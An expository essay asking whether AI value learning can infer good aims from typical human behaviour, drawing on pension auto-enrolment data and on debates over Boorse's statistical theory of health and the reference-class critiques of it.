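# Can value learning infer what is good from what is typical in human behaviour?

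## What is being asked, and why compare it with health?

In value learning, a machine infers its aims from evidence about people instead of getting them from its designers as a formula. Most of that evidence is behaviour, such as what people choose, what they avoid and which of the machine's actions they correct. The hope is that enough of this evidence will give the machine good aims. But behaviour shows only what is typical, meaning common in some stated population, while a claim about good aims is normative, meaning it concerns what is good or what somebody ought to do. Philosophers of medicine have argued since the 1970s about what looks like much the same step from the typical to the normative. Christopher Boorse proposed to define health by how the parts of a body typically work, and his critics doubt that facts about the typical can set a standard at all.

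### A pension plan and four claims

Many American employers offer a retirement plan called a 401(k), into which workers pay part of their wages. Traditionally, new employees had to sign up. Under automatic enrolment, the employer signs them up and lets them opt out. When one large company made the switch, the share of its recent hires in the plan rose from 37% to 86%, according to Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2024) in *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, a review of 25 years of their own research. Nearly two-thirds of the automatically enrolled workers had changed neither their contribution rate nor their investments when the researchers looked.

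Britain has made automatic enrolment in workplace pensions national policy. According to the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) report *Automatic enrolment* (2026), slightly more than 40% of eligible employees in the private sector took part in 2012, and by 2024 the share had reached 89%. Most savers also hold the default investment. In master trusts, which are large multi-employer schemes, 73% of members hold the scheme's main default, according to the trade publication Corporate Adviser.

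So staying in the default plan is typical. Somebody who hoped to learn from this what workers value might draw any of four conclusions:

- People commonly stay in the default plan.
- People want to be in it.
- Being in it is good for them.
- Staying in it is the right thing to do.

The figures show only that people commonly stay, not what they want. One company in the American review raised its default contribution from 3% of pay to 6%. Under the old default, 28% of employees with 15 to 24 months of service contributed 3%, and 24% contributed 6%. Under the new one, 4% contributed 3% and 49% contributed 6%. It is hard to believe that people hired under the new default wanted such different things for their retirement. A machine that treated the most common contribution as the one workers wanted would have inferred 3% in one period and 6% in the other, solely because a payroll setting had changed.

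The British evidence is more useful for judging whether the default is good for the people in it, and it suggests that a common contribution rate can be too low for some workers and high enough for others. The Second Pensions Commission's *Pensions 2050* (2026), an interim report to the government, finds that the legal minimum contribution has become "more of a norm than a minimum". A third of eligible private-sector employees, and half of the lowest paid, have contributions that only follow that minimum, currently 8% of a band of earnings. By one measure, 43% of working-age people are saving too little, though the commission suspects that this measure is too ambitious and identifies the wrong groups. Broome (2025), in *It's time to complete Britain's pensions revolution*, estimates that a typical earner can expect a retirement income of 51% of former pay, against a target of 67%. But she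 warns that a higher default could hurt some low earners, for whom the present system may already be adequate.

The claim about what is right goes further still. Suppose an employee wants the plan and would be better off in it, but has a parent who needs money for care this year. Whether she ought to keep paying in depends partly on what she owes her parent, which neither her preferences nor her own welfare determines.

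### What value learning tries to do

The LessWrong entry *Value Learning* traces the proposal to Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper *Learning What to Value*. Dewey suggested giving a machine many candidate utility functions instead of one. A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes, and a higher score means a better outcome by that rule. Each candidate has a probability that depends on what the machine has done and observed so far. The machine picks the action with the highest expected score, weighting each candidate by its probability.

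A machine that manages a worker's pay might assign a 70% probability to a function that gives most weight to her income in old age and 30% to one that gives most weight to cash in hand. It scores every possible deduction under both functions, weights the scores by these probabilities and chooses the deduction with the highest total. It then updates the probabilities as evidence arrives. If she leaves the default deduction alone for a year, the 70% should rise only if she was more likely to do so under the first function than under the second. Judging that requires an assumption about how wants turn into behaviour, which her inaction does not supply.

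The strongest version of the idea is called ambitious value learning. Shah (2018), in *What is ambitious value learning?*, defines it as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour for an AI system to maximise. The function has to capture what humans care about so well that a more capable system could pursue it and make the world better for people than they could have made it themselves. Shah contrasts this with imitation, which at best matches human performance. A machine can imitate a typical saver, and end up with a typical pension, without assessing whether that pension is any good, but to do better it needs some way to tell where the typical saver goes wrong.

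Shah treats the proposal as a way to define which behaviour we would want from an AI system, and leaves the engineering aside. He therefore allows it unlimited computing power and data nobody could collect, such as a person's reactions in any simulated environment, with false memories of how they got there. Even then, he thinks ambitious value learning is difficult and probably the wrong target. A reader objected in the discussion under his essay that someone with different experiences may become a different person with different values, in which case the simulations would not reveal one person's utility function. Shah replied that anyone who believes this has good reason to give up on the search for a true human utility function, and on any scheme in which a machine maximises one.

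### The pattern shared with health

To set the usual range for a blood test, a laboratory measures a sample of people and finds the range that most of them fall into. It then flags any patient whose result lies outside that range. Boorse's biostatistical theory uses a refined version of this method to define health, comparing an individual's functioning with what is typical for members of the same species, sex and age group. Both methods involve observing a population, finding what is typical in it, and judging individuals against that. Value learning can follow the same steps, using data on human choices to judge a machine's possible actions.

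The comparison with health is inexact in two ways. First, a value learner need not compute an average. What is typical usually enters through an assumption about people, for instance that they choose better options more often than worse ones, so that a frequent choice is evidence of a valued one. Second, a theory of what people value has to take account of what they want, and organs don't want anything. Even so, working out what a person is after from what they do resembles working out what an organ is for from what it does. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, and a physiologist who has recorded both must still decide that hearts are for pumping.

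The comparison with health is an argument that needs testing. It is useful because critics of statistical definitions of health have had decades to work out where those definitions go wrong, and anyone who wants to infer good aims from common behaviour can check whether the same objections apply.

### How "normal" came to mean both average and ideal

Much of the history of confusing the common with the good involves the word "normal". *Normal*, an NYU Press reference entry, opens with a passage in which the philosopher and physician Georges Canguilhem points out that the word comes from *norma*, the Latin for a carpenter's T-square. A carpenter uses a T-square to check which planks are out of square, not to describe the planks in the workshop.

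Early nineteenth-century physicians used the word in something like this sense, and by the normal state they meant the healthy one. In *The Average Isn't Normal*, Cowles and Knobe trace the statistical sense to the mathematicians Laplace and Gauss, who used the bell-shaped curve to describe people's errors in measuring a quantity with a single true value. If several astronomers measure the position of one star, their results scatter, and the average is a good estimate of the star's true position.

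In the 1830s the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet applied the astronomers' method to people. He measured populations and described an "average man" at the centre of the curve, where the astronomers had placed the star's true position. According to an interview about Quetelet in the magazine Cabinet, no actual person has all the traits of the average man, yet Quetelet in some ways treated him as more real than actual people, and treated the spread around him as a distribution of error. The astronomers' readings could be wrong because they were all measurements of one star, which had a true position. Measurements of human height or conduct are taken from many people who really do differ, so calling those differences errors assumes that people should have matched the average.

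Canguilhem (2000) made the classic case against this way of thinking in *The Normal and the Pathological*, which first appeared in 1943. The physician François Broussais had argued that disease is just an excess or lack of some ordinary process relative to the norm, and the philosopher Auguste Comte had taken up this doctrine. Canguilhem objects that Comte never provides a criterion for the norm. When Comte tries to say what sets the limits of normal variation, he appeals to "harmony", which Canguilhem finds more aesthetic and moral than scientific.

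The physiologist Claude Bernard had a better version, supported by measurements. He showed that healthy blood always contains sugar, and that in diabetes the amount rises until sugar spills into the urine. Canguilhem accepts that this was progress, but he notes that Bernard, too, mixes words of quantity with words such as "disproportion", which already imply that something is wrong. He also argues that health and illness can lie on a continuous scale and still differ in more than quantity. In his account, the judgement that a state is unhealthy starts with the living creature, which is never indifferent to its conditions. A sick person finds a state bad and wants to be rid of it, and that gives medicine its aim. Canguilhem concludes that the biological normal is "a concept of value and not a concept of statistical reality".

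One of his examples, which the magazine New Humanist quotes, is short sight, which is normal enough in a farming or herding society and abnormal in a sailor or a pilot. The eye is the same, but people need different things from it. A defender of the statistical view could answer that sight may be defective even where nobody needs it to be sharp. That reply has some force, but the defender must still say what the defect is.

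Cowles and Knobe describe how, by 1900, the word "normal" still implied approval in medicine, while scientists in other fields used it to mean something close to "average". The sociologist Émile Durkheim could write of a normal rate of suicide without seeming to praise suicide. Francis Galton, who founded the eugenics movement, regarded normal intelligence as a shortcoming to improve upon. The statistician Karl Pearson complained in 1920 that the name "normal curve" led people to think every other distribution was abnormal.

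The philosopher Ian Hacking is less inclined to see a clean separation between what is usual and what is good. His *The Taming of Chance* (1990) connects Durkheim's early work on suicide to older pairings of happiness with health and the normal with the abnormal, and notes that Durkheim presented his first book as a science of morality. Hacking writes that the new statistical laws about people carried connotations of normalcy and of deviation from the norm. In his account, "normal" can describe how things usually are and, without any change of tone, how they ought to be. He also finds two opposite attitudes to the average. Durkheim treats the normal as the healthy condition from which a society may fall away, while Galton treats it as mediocrity that a people should rise above. Both men could accept the same figures, so their disagreement about whether the average was good must have come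 from something else.

### From behaviour to wants, and from wants to the good

To learn good aims from common behaviour, a learner has to use what people do to infer what they want, and then use what they want to infer what is good. Either step can fail even if the other succeeds.

People's behaviour can be a poor guide to what they want. In a survey that Beshears and colleagues ran in 2001 at a large American employer, 68% of employees felt they were saving too little and 24% planned to save more soon, but only 3% did. Their behaviour alone suggests that most were content with their savings, despite their answers. Other evidence supports the answers. When one company required every employee to choose a contribution rate by a deadline, participation in its savings plan after three months was 28 percentage points higher than when employees could sign up in their own time. This fits the idea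 that many wanted to save but kept putting it off. To learn this, the researchers had to compare two enrolment systems and use a hypothesis about procrastination, because counting who was in the plan would not have been enough.

It is also not always clear which acts are mistakes. Many American workers take money out of the plan when they leave a job, which is a large part of why automatic enrolment adds much less to long-run savings than its first-year results suggest. These withdrawals may show weakness of will, or they may equally be sensible, as the same researchers note, since someone between jobs can badly need cash. In the discussion of his essay, Shah makes the general point that a system needs a good model of people's mistakes if it is to do better than people would do for themselves.

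Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, explains why it would not be enough for a machine to have such a model and get everyone's wants right. He distinguishes several things a designer might align a machine with, including a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (those that show in choices), ideal preferences, interests and values. These can differ because people can be wrong in what they choose and also in what they believe to be good. Gabriel sees reasons to keep training machines to understand human values and intuitions, but he claims that inference from data about people, however much there is, cannot by itself settle what a machine ought to do.

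A low-paid worker may sincerely want a bigger pension but be worse off if she saves for one. Broome reports that when British default contributions rose, employees cut their spending by only 34p for each pound of take-home pay they lost. The rest reduced their accessible savings or added to their debt. One in three working-age adults in Britain lives in a family with less than £1,000 in savings. More observations of this worker could give a machine stronger evidence that she wants the pension. To conclude that it should raise her contributions, the machine would also need a standard for weighing her income in old age against next month's rent.

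## How does the biostatistical theory define health by what is typical?

Doctors traditionally define health as the absence of disease, but this definition helps only if we already know what a disease is. In the 1970s, the philosopher Christopher Boorse tried to define disease. He held that facts alone determine whether a condition is a disease, a position philosophers now call naturalism about health. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health*, his version of naturalism is the most influential. In *On the Distinction between Disease and Illness*, Boorse (1975) rejected the view, held by most writers of the time, that to call a condition unhealthy is at least partly to judge it bad. He named that view normativism.

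In *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, Boorse (1977) relies partly on statistical facts, but he does not equate the healthy with the common. He points out that an unusual condition can be healthy, and gives red hair and type O blood as examples. (Type O is one of the most common blood groups, so AB would be a better example.) Common conditions can also be unhealthy. Polluted air may irritate nearly everybody's lungs, and Boorse adds a separate clause to count such environmental damage as disease.

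### The four clauses

Leaving that addition aside, the definition runs roughly as follows:

1. The reference class, which is the group to compare an individual with, is an age group of one sex of a species.
2. A normal function of a part or process is a contribution that it typically makes, within that group, to the individual's survival and reproduction.
3. A member of the group is healthy if each part inside the body is ready to do all its normal work whenever the occasion typically calls for it, and at least as efficiently as is typical.
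4. A disease is a kind of internal condition that brings at least one of these abilities below the typical level of efficiency.

Boorse uses "disease" very broadly, to include birth defects, broken bones and gunshot wounds. The American Medical Association's list of diseases, which he used for test cases, included them too. He needs this breadth because he defines health as the absence of disease. If injuries were not diseases, someone killed by a gunshot could still count as perfectly healthy.

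The second clause depends on what a function is. Boorse starts by observing that organisms pursue goals, in the sense that they adjust to changes around them in ways that keep producing the same result. Small goals serve larger ones. For example, a spider's cells make certain compounds that let its muscles contract, which lets it spin a web and catch prey. A part's function is what it contributes to the goals at the top of this hierarchy. The heart's function is to pump rather than to make noise, because only the pumping typically helps to keep the animal alive. The contribution has to be typical as well as useful. If a squirrel caught its tail in a crack and so escaped being run over, protection from cars would not become a function of squirrels' tails.

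Statistics cannot pick the goals at the top. The same behaviour may help an individual to survive, its species to survive, its genes to spread and its ecosystem to stay in balance. Boorse concedes that a biologist's interests determine which of these to treat as the highest goal, and that geneticists and ecologists may choose differently. He settles on individual survival and reproduction because physiology textbooks seem to. Once somebody has made that choice, whether a part contributes to the goal is a matter of fact. (Some rival theories look instead to the effects for which natural selection favoured a part in the past, while Boorse asks what it contributes now.)

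Boorse calls the typical functions of a kind of organism, taken together, its species design. Biologists arrive at a textbook description of the frog or the shark by averaging over a sample large enough that individual quirks, injuries and diseases drop out, so possibly no living frog matches the description in every respect. Quetelet arrived at his average man by a similar method, but Boorse draws a different conclusion from it. He calls the resulting ideal "statistical, not moral or esthetic", so departing from it is not a moral fault.

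Not every departure counts against an animal's health, either. Where a species has several established forms of a trait, the design includes them all. Human blood, for example, can be A, B, AB or O, and human eyes can be blue, brown or green. Differences of sex and age are too systematic to list this way because they involve whole sets of traits that go together, so the first clause deals with them separately. Being unable to walk is unhealthy in an adult but not in a baby. The philosopher Elselijn Kingma has since asked what justifies dividing people by age and sex rather than in other ways.

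Boorse's best evidence that doctors classify by what is typical comes from pairs of cases. Haemophilia is a disease, but the inability to regrow a severed leg is not, even though permanently losing a leg is serious. Human blood typically clots, and human legs typically don't regrow. If we belonged to a species that regenerates its limbs, he says, a person who couldn't would count as diseased. Similarly, health requires a person to make insulin but not vitamin C, because human bodies make only insulin. Colour blindness is a disease, while our inability to smell carbon monoxide, which he thinks probably kills more people, is not. These classifications are hard to explain by how much harm each condition does. They support his account of how medicine sorts conditions, but they give no reason to think the human design is good, since a species that could smell carbon monoxide would be better off.

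Doctors' usage doesn't always fit Boorse's definition. In situs inversus totalis, a rare condition, the organs of the chest and abdomen are arranged as a mirror image of the usual layout. Some medical writers describe it as a defect or malformation. Boorse (2024), in *Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory*, replies that if it has no ill effect on survival or reproduction, it is abnormal only in the statistical sense. He thinks writers who call such conditions pathological confuse the unusual with the unhealthy. Here he is correcting medical usage as well as describing it. In 1977 he had been more cautious about oddly shaped ears, which the medical association's list included but his definition leaves out. He suggested that some such entries might be there for convenience in record-keeping, and accepted the rest as anomalies for his theory.

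### An example: lung efficiency

Suppose that physiologists measure how efficiently the lungs of women in their forties take up oxygen. The scores follow a bell-shaped curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 15. Suppose also that they treat the lowest 2.5% of scores as below typical efficiency. On a bell-shaped curve, that region begins 1.96 standard deviations below the mean:

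100 − (1.96 × 15) = 70.6

A patient who scores 68 falls below this line. If the cause is some state of her lungs, she has a disease.

Her diagnosis depends on the choice of 2.5%. If the physiologists had chosen the lowest 1%, the line would fall at about 65.1 and she would be healthy. If they had chosen the lowest 5%, it would fall at about 75.3, and a woman scoring 72, who is healthy under the 2.5% cutoff, would also count as diseased. Neither woman's lungs would be any different. Boorse accepts this and says that the distance below the mean can only be chosen by convention. He adds that the exact line usually doesn't matter in practice, because most diseases involve deficits that are unusual by any reasonable standard. That seems right for a patient who scores 30, but the diagnosis of the patient who scores 68 still depends on the convention.

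The cut-off is also one-sided. A score of 132 is as unusual as a score of 68, but the woman who scores 132 is healthy, as is a long-distance runner with an extraordinary heart. An ordinary blood test, by contrast, flags unusually high results too. A high result can be a sign of disease, and Boorse allows for that by considering how well a process serves its goal, not how much of it there is. The thyroid gland's function, for example, is to secrete the right amount of hormone. A gland that secretes too much performs this function badly, and the excess damages the body just as a shortage does.

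Hausman (2014), in *Health and Functional Efficiency*, treats comparisons of efficiency as central to the biostatistical theory and statistics as only a way to pick out the healthy level. On this reading, physiologists must first know what lungs do and how to tell when one pair does it better than another. They can then use population statistics to decide how well lungs must work to count as healthy.

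Whether the lung patient counts as diseased also depends on age and sex, because the definition compares people with others of the same age group and sex. Suppose that women in their eighties have a mean score of 75 and a standard deviation of 12. A woman of 85 who scores 68 is only slightly below her group's average, so she counts as healthy, although a woman half her age with the same score would count as diseased.

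It also matters when the physiologists take their measurements. The younger patient may get all the oxygen she needs while sitting and have trouble only when she climbs stairs. Boorse therefore defines health by a part's readiness to function on typical occasions, not by how it is functioning at the moment. A haemophiliac protected from every injury still has a disease, even if his blood never needs to clot, and so does a diabetic who takes insulin daily.

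Finally, the theory applies to every internal part, so a good overall score is not enough to make someone healthy. Emphysema destroys the walls of the lungs' small air spaces, but Boorse reports from a pathology textbook that it produces no symptoms until at least a third of the working lung tissue is out of action. A woman who scores 95 might have a patch of emphysema. On Boorse's account she has a lung disease, though she may live to an old age without finding out.

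### What calling something a disease leaves open

Boorse insists that the arithmetic does not imply that the patient at 68 is worse off than other people. A disease can be useful. Cowpox could save a person's life during a smallpox epidemic, since it protects against the deadlier infection, and short sight would be an advantage if it kept someone out of the infantry. Both are still diseases because they involve functioning below the norm for the species. Conversely, many unwelcome conditions are not diseases. Boorse remarks that being short may reduce a person's quality of life more, in the long run, than a minor allergy.

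Boorse therefore has an answer to Canguilhem, who thought short sight abnormal in a sailor but not in a shepherd. For Boorse, both men have the same defect, because their eyes focus less well than human eyes typically do, though it may matter more to one than to the other. In his view, medicine has no concept of a condition that is pathological for one person in one environment, though the condition may be bad for that person there. He and Canguilhem could agree about everything that happens to the shepherd and the sailor and still disagree about whether "pathological" should depend on how well the eye works or on how short sight affects the person's life.

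According to Boorse, judging that something is a disease neither implies nor follows from judging that somebody needs treatment. Doctors cannot cure every disease, and they also treat people who have none, for example by prescribing contraceptives or performing cosmetic surgery.

In the 1975 paper, Boorse compares a healthy body with a 1965 Volkswagen in perfect mechanical condition. The car is in perfect condition when it matches its designer's specifications, whether or not the design is any good. An owner who fits a high-performance carburettor may have a better car, but not a Volkswagen in better mechanical condition. An instrument of torture can also be in perfect working order. The comparison shows how a standard can be purely descriptive, but the analogy is looser on where the standard comes from. Volkswagen's engineers wrote specifications for the sort of car they wanted. Nobody wrote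 any for the human body, so Boorse has to infer its design from what bodies typically do.

Boorse accepts that doctors cannot practise medicine without values. He distinguishes theoretical health from practical health. Theoretical health is the absence of disease, and belongs to the science that medicine draws on. Practical health is roughly the absence of treatable illness. It is less demanding, since almost everybody has some disease but most people are not ill.

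In the 1975 account, an illness is a disease that is serious enough to incapacitate, is undesirable for the person who has it, entitles that person to special treatment, and excuses conduct that others could normally criticise. Athlete's foot is a disease but not an illness, and a single dental cavity does not justify sick leave. The distinction also explains why biologists talk about diseases in fruit flies, but nobody says that a fly died after an illness, even if it was listless before it died. People do not excuse flies from anything, so the concept of illness does not apply to them.

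Boorse has since loosened this scheme. In his 2024 reply to Jerome Wakefield, who argues that a condition must do harm to count as a disorder, he notes that "illness" is too narrow to cover all harmful dysfunction, since blindness and paraplegia are serious but do not make a person ill. He now prefers to start from the bare concept of disease and add whatever a given purpose requires. An insurer may need to know which diseases its policies should cover, and a court may need to know which ones remove criminal responsibility. Both involve a judgement about what somebody deserves or owes. Boorse makes that judgement an explicit addition to the concept of disease, whereas Wakefield includes harm in the concept of disorder itself.

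### Typical kidneys and typical desires

If "healthy" does not mean "good", we need to explain why almost everyone wants to be healthy. Boorse gives two reasons. First, most people want to survive, and many want children, so they already share the goals that define physiological function. Second, working organs, such as kidneys, are useful for nearly any purpose. Health is therefore valuable as a means, to the extent that it serves goals people can justify on other grounds. If people could reach the same goals better in some other way, such as Boorse's example of replacing the legs below the knee with a nuclear-powered hovercraft, having a typical body would have no value in itself.

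The leading theory of health as typical function does not infer what is good from what is typical. Boorse uses what is typical to conclude that a part is working as it does in most of the species. To conclude that this is good, he adds premises about what people want and what they can justify. His theory is therefore not a precedent for inferring good aims from common behaviour, because he declines to make that kind of inference even for kidneys, where it would rarely be wrong.

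He thinks the inference is much riskier for desires. A desire helps to set a person's purposes, so it cannot be neutral between them as a kidney is. To find out whether typical desires are worth having, people have to consult their desires, which may be the ones in question. His example in 1975 was homosexuality, which the American Psychiatric Association had stopped classifying as a disorder two years earlier. He thought it possible that homosexual desire departs from the species design, because one function of sexual desire is to promote reproduction. But he could see only one good reason for anyone to want the typical desire instead, that it might make them happier, and he said that this would need evidence. A typical desire may also be bad. He notes that if Freud and the zoologist Konrad Lorenz were right that human beings have an aggressive drive, then a large part of the normal mind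 is less than admirable.

This bears on value learning, which concerns desires rather than organs. If Freud and Lorenz were right, a machine that correctly identified typical human motives would find aggression among them, and Boorse's method would give no reason to exclude it.

A second difficulty is in doing better than what is typical, as Shah's ambitious value learning requires. Many health writers want health to mean something more than freedom from disease, such as fitness or the full development of a person's abilities. Boorse argues that the species design does not determine what this would be, and that such ideals are "not discoverable, but only advocable". Treatment below the norm always aims to bring the patient back up to it, but there are many ways to improve on the norm, and they can conflict. Nobody can become both the best sprinter and the best weightlifter that their inheritance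 allows, and no fact about typical human bodies makes one of these healthier than the other, so somebody has to decide which abilities are worth having.

The same seems to hold for the pension saver. Figures on what workers typically do might help a machine notice that one of them has fallen far behind the rest. It cannot learn from those figures whether a life better than the typical one would have more income in old age or more money while the children are young. A value learner does have evidence that a physiologist lacks, because it can ask people which they would prefer, or watch what they choose when both are available. But it is then using their preferences to judge what counts as better, and Boorse's argument does not show that typical preferences are good ones.

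## Can typical function settle what is healthy without value judgements?

Boorse uses facts about typical functioning only to decide whether a person is healthy, not whether health is good. He claims that deciding whether someone is healthy requires no value judgement. His critics reply that somebody must first choose which people to compare, in what surroundings, which goals to judge their functioning by and how strict to be, and that facts about typical functioning do not determine those choices.

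### Whom to compare with whom

Boorse needs reference classes because healthy people differ. A woman with the testosterone level of a typical man generally counts as unwell, though that level is healthy in a man. Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, shows why Boorse's choice of classes needs a justification. If physiologists gave unusually heavy drinkers their own reference class, most of these drinkers' livers would count as healthy on Boorse's definition, because they work about as well as is typical for that class.

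Kingma points out that Boorse cannot deny heavy drinkers their own class on the grounds that drinking has damaged their livers. That would rely on a distinction between health and disease to choose the classes, when the classes are supposed to help him draw that distinction. He also cannot simply list the right classes. If facts alone settle who is healthy, some fact must make "women" a proper reference class and "short-sighted people" an improper one.

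Boorse requires "a natural class of organisms of uniform functional design", and Kingma tests whether each part of the phrase can exclude classes of people with a disease. If "natural" means found in nature, people with diabetes form a natural class. If it means common, short-sighted people qualify more easily than queen bees, which are rare but surely deserve their own class. Uniformity doesn't help, because doctors can recognise a disease only if the people who have it resemble one another. Design doesn't help if it means genetic makeup, because Down's syndrome and Huntington's disease are as genetic as being male. Appealing to evolution doesn't easily solve the problem either, since natural selection helps to maintain sickle-cell anaemia as well as differences in eye colour.

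To show how much depends on the choice of reference classes, Kingma imagines a theory called the XST, which is identical to Boorse's biostatistical theory (BST) except that it also divides people by sexual orientation. On the BST, as she reads it, homosexuality is a disease because it interferes with men's typical reproductive function. The XST compares gay men with other gay men, and so counts them as healthy. Whether homosexuality is a disease therefore depends on which theory is correct, and Kingma finds no fact that could decide this. She concludes that choosing the reference classes is a value judgement, which may reflect assumptions about normal sexual attraction.

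Kingma expects Boorse to answer with a comparison he made in 1997, when he was defending his choice of goals. Choosing to build a house of wood instead of concrete is evaluative, but this does not make the concepts of wood and concrete evaluative. Similarly, the distinction Boorse describes could be factual whatever reasons doctors had for taking an interest in it. Kingma accepts this reply, but thinks it leaves Boorse with a more modest theory. Once somebody has fixed the classes, facts determine who is healthy. But a man who wants to know whether his homosexuality is a disease learns only that it is one under the BST's classes and not under the XST's.

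Boorse answered her in 2014 with an analogy that Werkhoven (2020), in *Health and Reference Classes*, reports and criticises. Suppose one theory defines a mare as an adult female horse and another as an adult female mammal. They disagree about whether a sow is a mare, but nobody needs values to settle that. Boorse thinks professional medical usage settles the choice of reference classes in the same way. Werkhoven shares Boorse's naturalism but finds this argument unconvincing, because anyone who knows English knows that a sow is not a mare, whereas people can know what "disease" means without knowing whether homosexuality is one. A critic can also say that medical usage reflects doctors' values.

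Medical usage has changed on this question. The psychiatrist Robert Spitzer justified the American Psychiatric Association's 1973 decision to stop classifying homosexuality as a disorder by arguing that it was harmless, whether or not it involved a dysfunction. Boorse argued in 2024 that if psychiatrists require a disorder to be harmful, they have departed from the rest of medicine. He may be right, but he has to decide which doctors' usage counts, and he can't settle that by looking at how doctors use the word.

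Werkhoven offers three replies of his own. To the charge of circularity, he answers that people can understand "typical function within an age group of one sex" without already knowing what health is. Boorse uses familiar cases of health and disease to justify his definition, but philosophers test most definitions this way. Someone with a theory of causation, for example, checks it against clear cases of cause and effect. This seems a good answer, but it makes it more important to know whether judgements about the familiar cases are evaluative.

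Werkhoven argues that a definition of disease need not include value judgements. Even if people first called conditions unhealthy because they disliked them, those conditions might turn out to share some factual feature, and a definition based on that feature would contain no values. People prized gold for its looks long before chemists could define it by its atomic number, without reference to its looks. By contrast, all that weeds have in common is that somebody doesn't want them there. Werkhoven in effect thinks that disease is more like gold than weeds. He relies on cases like Boorse's, in which a disease is useful or an unwelcome condition is not a disease.

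Such cases are good evidence against the crude view that a disease is whatever people dislike. They are weaker evidence against Kingma's argument, because doctors could choose their reference classes for evaluative reasons without disliking every condition that then counts as a disease.

Finally, Werkhoven argues that we can choose between the BST and its rivals without consulting values. The BST is simpler than the XST, and it fits clear cases of disease better than a theory that gives short-sighted people their own reference class. For contested conditions, he argues that if it makes sense to ask whether a condition is a disease, we must be able to compare people who have it with people who don't, so it cannot define a reference class. He thinks it makes sense to ask this about short sight and homosexuality, but not about being a parrot or being female. He admits that age is harder, because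 people associate health with youth.

However, people can change their minds about which questions make sense. In 1970 many psychiatrists thought it sensible to ask whether homosexuality was a disease. Many people would now find that question as odd as asking whether being female is a disease, and by Werkhoven's test they could then accept sexual orientation as a reference class. This shift came at least partly from a change in people's attitude to homosexuality, which the test was meant to exclude.

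Other defenders of Boorse have looked for a value-free answer. In *A naturalist response to Kingma's critique of naturalist accounts of disease*, Hershenov (2020) argues that naturalists can defend their reference classes and goals without circularity, arbitrariness or value judgements. In *A note on being healthy*, Wiśniewski (2012) suggests that the members of a reference class must not share a feature that lowers their chances of survival or reproduction by the standard of the whole species. Heavy drinkers and diabetics therefore do not qualify as reference classes.

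In a reply with the same title, Kingma (2012) points out that men also fail the test, since they die younger than women in nearly every society. If only a large reduction in prospects counted, people with the common cold would qualify for a class of their own. Wiśniewski had argued that old people pass because passing time alone does not cause their weakness. By that reasoning, people with sugar in their urine also pass, because their diabetes makes them ill, not the sugar. If the cause doesn't matter and only the group's prospects count, newborn babies fail the test.

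Boorse's remarks suggest a better defence. For Boorse, the sexes need separate classes because their traits go together in two coherent functional designs. Heavy drinkers have no such separate design. They have the same kind of liver as everybody else, but it contributes less to their survival. This is a reason to divide people by sex and not by drinking habits, and it does not depend on disapproving of drink. The defence also works for children, who have functions that adults lack, such as enlarging the skeleton. It works less well for the old, since much of ageing is the loss of functions they used to have. Boorse found it puzzling that doctors do not always treat old age as a stage with its own norms. In the lung example, the 85-year-old woman who scored 68 counted as healthy only because she was compared with other women in their eighties.

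Medical practice also poses a problem for Boorse. Binney (2024), in *Reference-Class Problems Are Real*, studies how doctors diagnose low bone mineral density in children. Besides age, sex and species, doctors consider the child's stage of puberty, skeletal maturity, body size and muscle mass. Binney argues that they calibrate these reference classes using what they already know about health and disease. They also choose them for practical reasons, such as predicting which children will have fractures from fragile bones.

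If a 14-year-old boy starts puberty late, his bones may look thin compared with those of other 14-year-olds but typical compared with those of boys at the same stage of puberty. A doctor who thinks the delay is harmless has reason to prefer the comparison by stage of puberty, while one who suspects a hormone disorder has reason to be wary of it. Both doctors use a view about what is healthy to choose the comparison.

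This is better evidence that doctors rely on prior knowledge of disease than that they rely on values, and Werkhoven doesn't object to prior knowledge. But Boorse treats medical practice as the main evidence for his theory, and in this case doctors don't keep to his reference classes. Their practical reasons are also harder for him to set aside, because they want to predict fractures in order to prevent them.

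### When nearly everyone is ill

In the lung example, a patient who scored 68 was diseased because the line fell at 70.6. Suppose that air pollution lowers the mean score from 100 to 85 and leaves the standard deviation at 15. The patient happens to live where the air is still clean, and her score remains 68. The line now falls at:

85 − (1.96 × 15) = 55.6

She now counts as healthy, though her lungs take up no more oxygen than before. About one woman in six now scores below the old cutoff, but only 2.5% count as diseased, the same share as before the pollution.

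Dropping the fixed percentage doesn't help. Hausman thinks it is a mistake to read Boorse as saying that a fixed share of people must be unhealthy. On his reading, functioning is pathological when it is appreciably worse than the median, the level that half the group exceeds. But the pollution lowers the median too, and the patient is now closer to it than she was before.

Diseases can be common. Thorell (2021), in *Pathology as Reduced Efficiency*, repeats two examples from the philosopher Peter Schwartz. About 30% of dogs in some breeds have a malformed hip joint, and more than 17% of men over 70 have urinary trouble from an enlarged prostate. Both groups are too large to fit into the lowest 2.5% or even the lowest 5%.

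Boorse knew in 1977 that doctors recognise some diseases that nearly everybody has, such as tooth decay. Part of his answer is to apply his theory to each location in the body separately. Most people have some decay, but a cavity at a particular spot on a particular molar is unusual. The same reasoning covers emphysema, which pathologists find in as many as half of all people, usually in scattered patches. This argument fails when the damage is spread evenly, as when polluted air irritates everybody's lungs or arteries thicken throughout the body with age.

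For such cases he has a clause that also counts as a disease "a limitation on functional ability caused by environmental agents", even if everybody has it. In the polluted city, this clause sensibly counts all the women with pollution damage as diseased, whatever their rank. But it compares their lungs with what those lungs could do in cleaner air, so the standard is no longer what is typical.

It is also hard to say which external influences should count as causes of disease. Muscles are weaker in people who never have to lift anything, and children with a poor diet don't grow as tall. Boorse relies on a distinction of degree between internal and external causes, like the one biologists use when they say that a trait is under genetic control. But most bodily traits depend on both. If every external influence that reduced an ability counted, nearly everyone would have many diseases just from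 living in less than ideal surroundings.

Boorse acknowledges another limit of the clause, which allows for universal injuries but not for a universal genetic disease. A decline in old age that has internal causes and is typical for that age cannot count as a disease, although some medical writers list such declines as diseases. He regards these cases as anomalies that need more work, not as a refutation.

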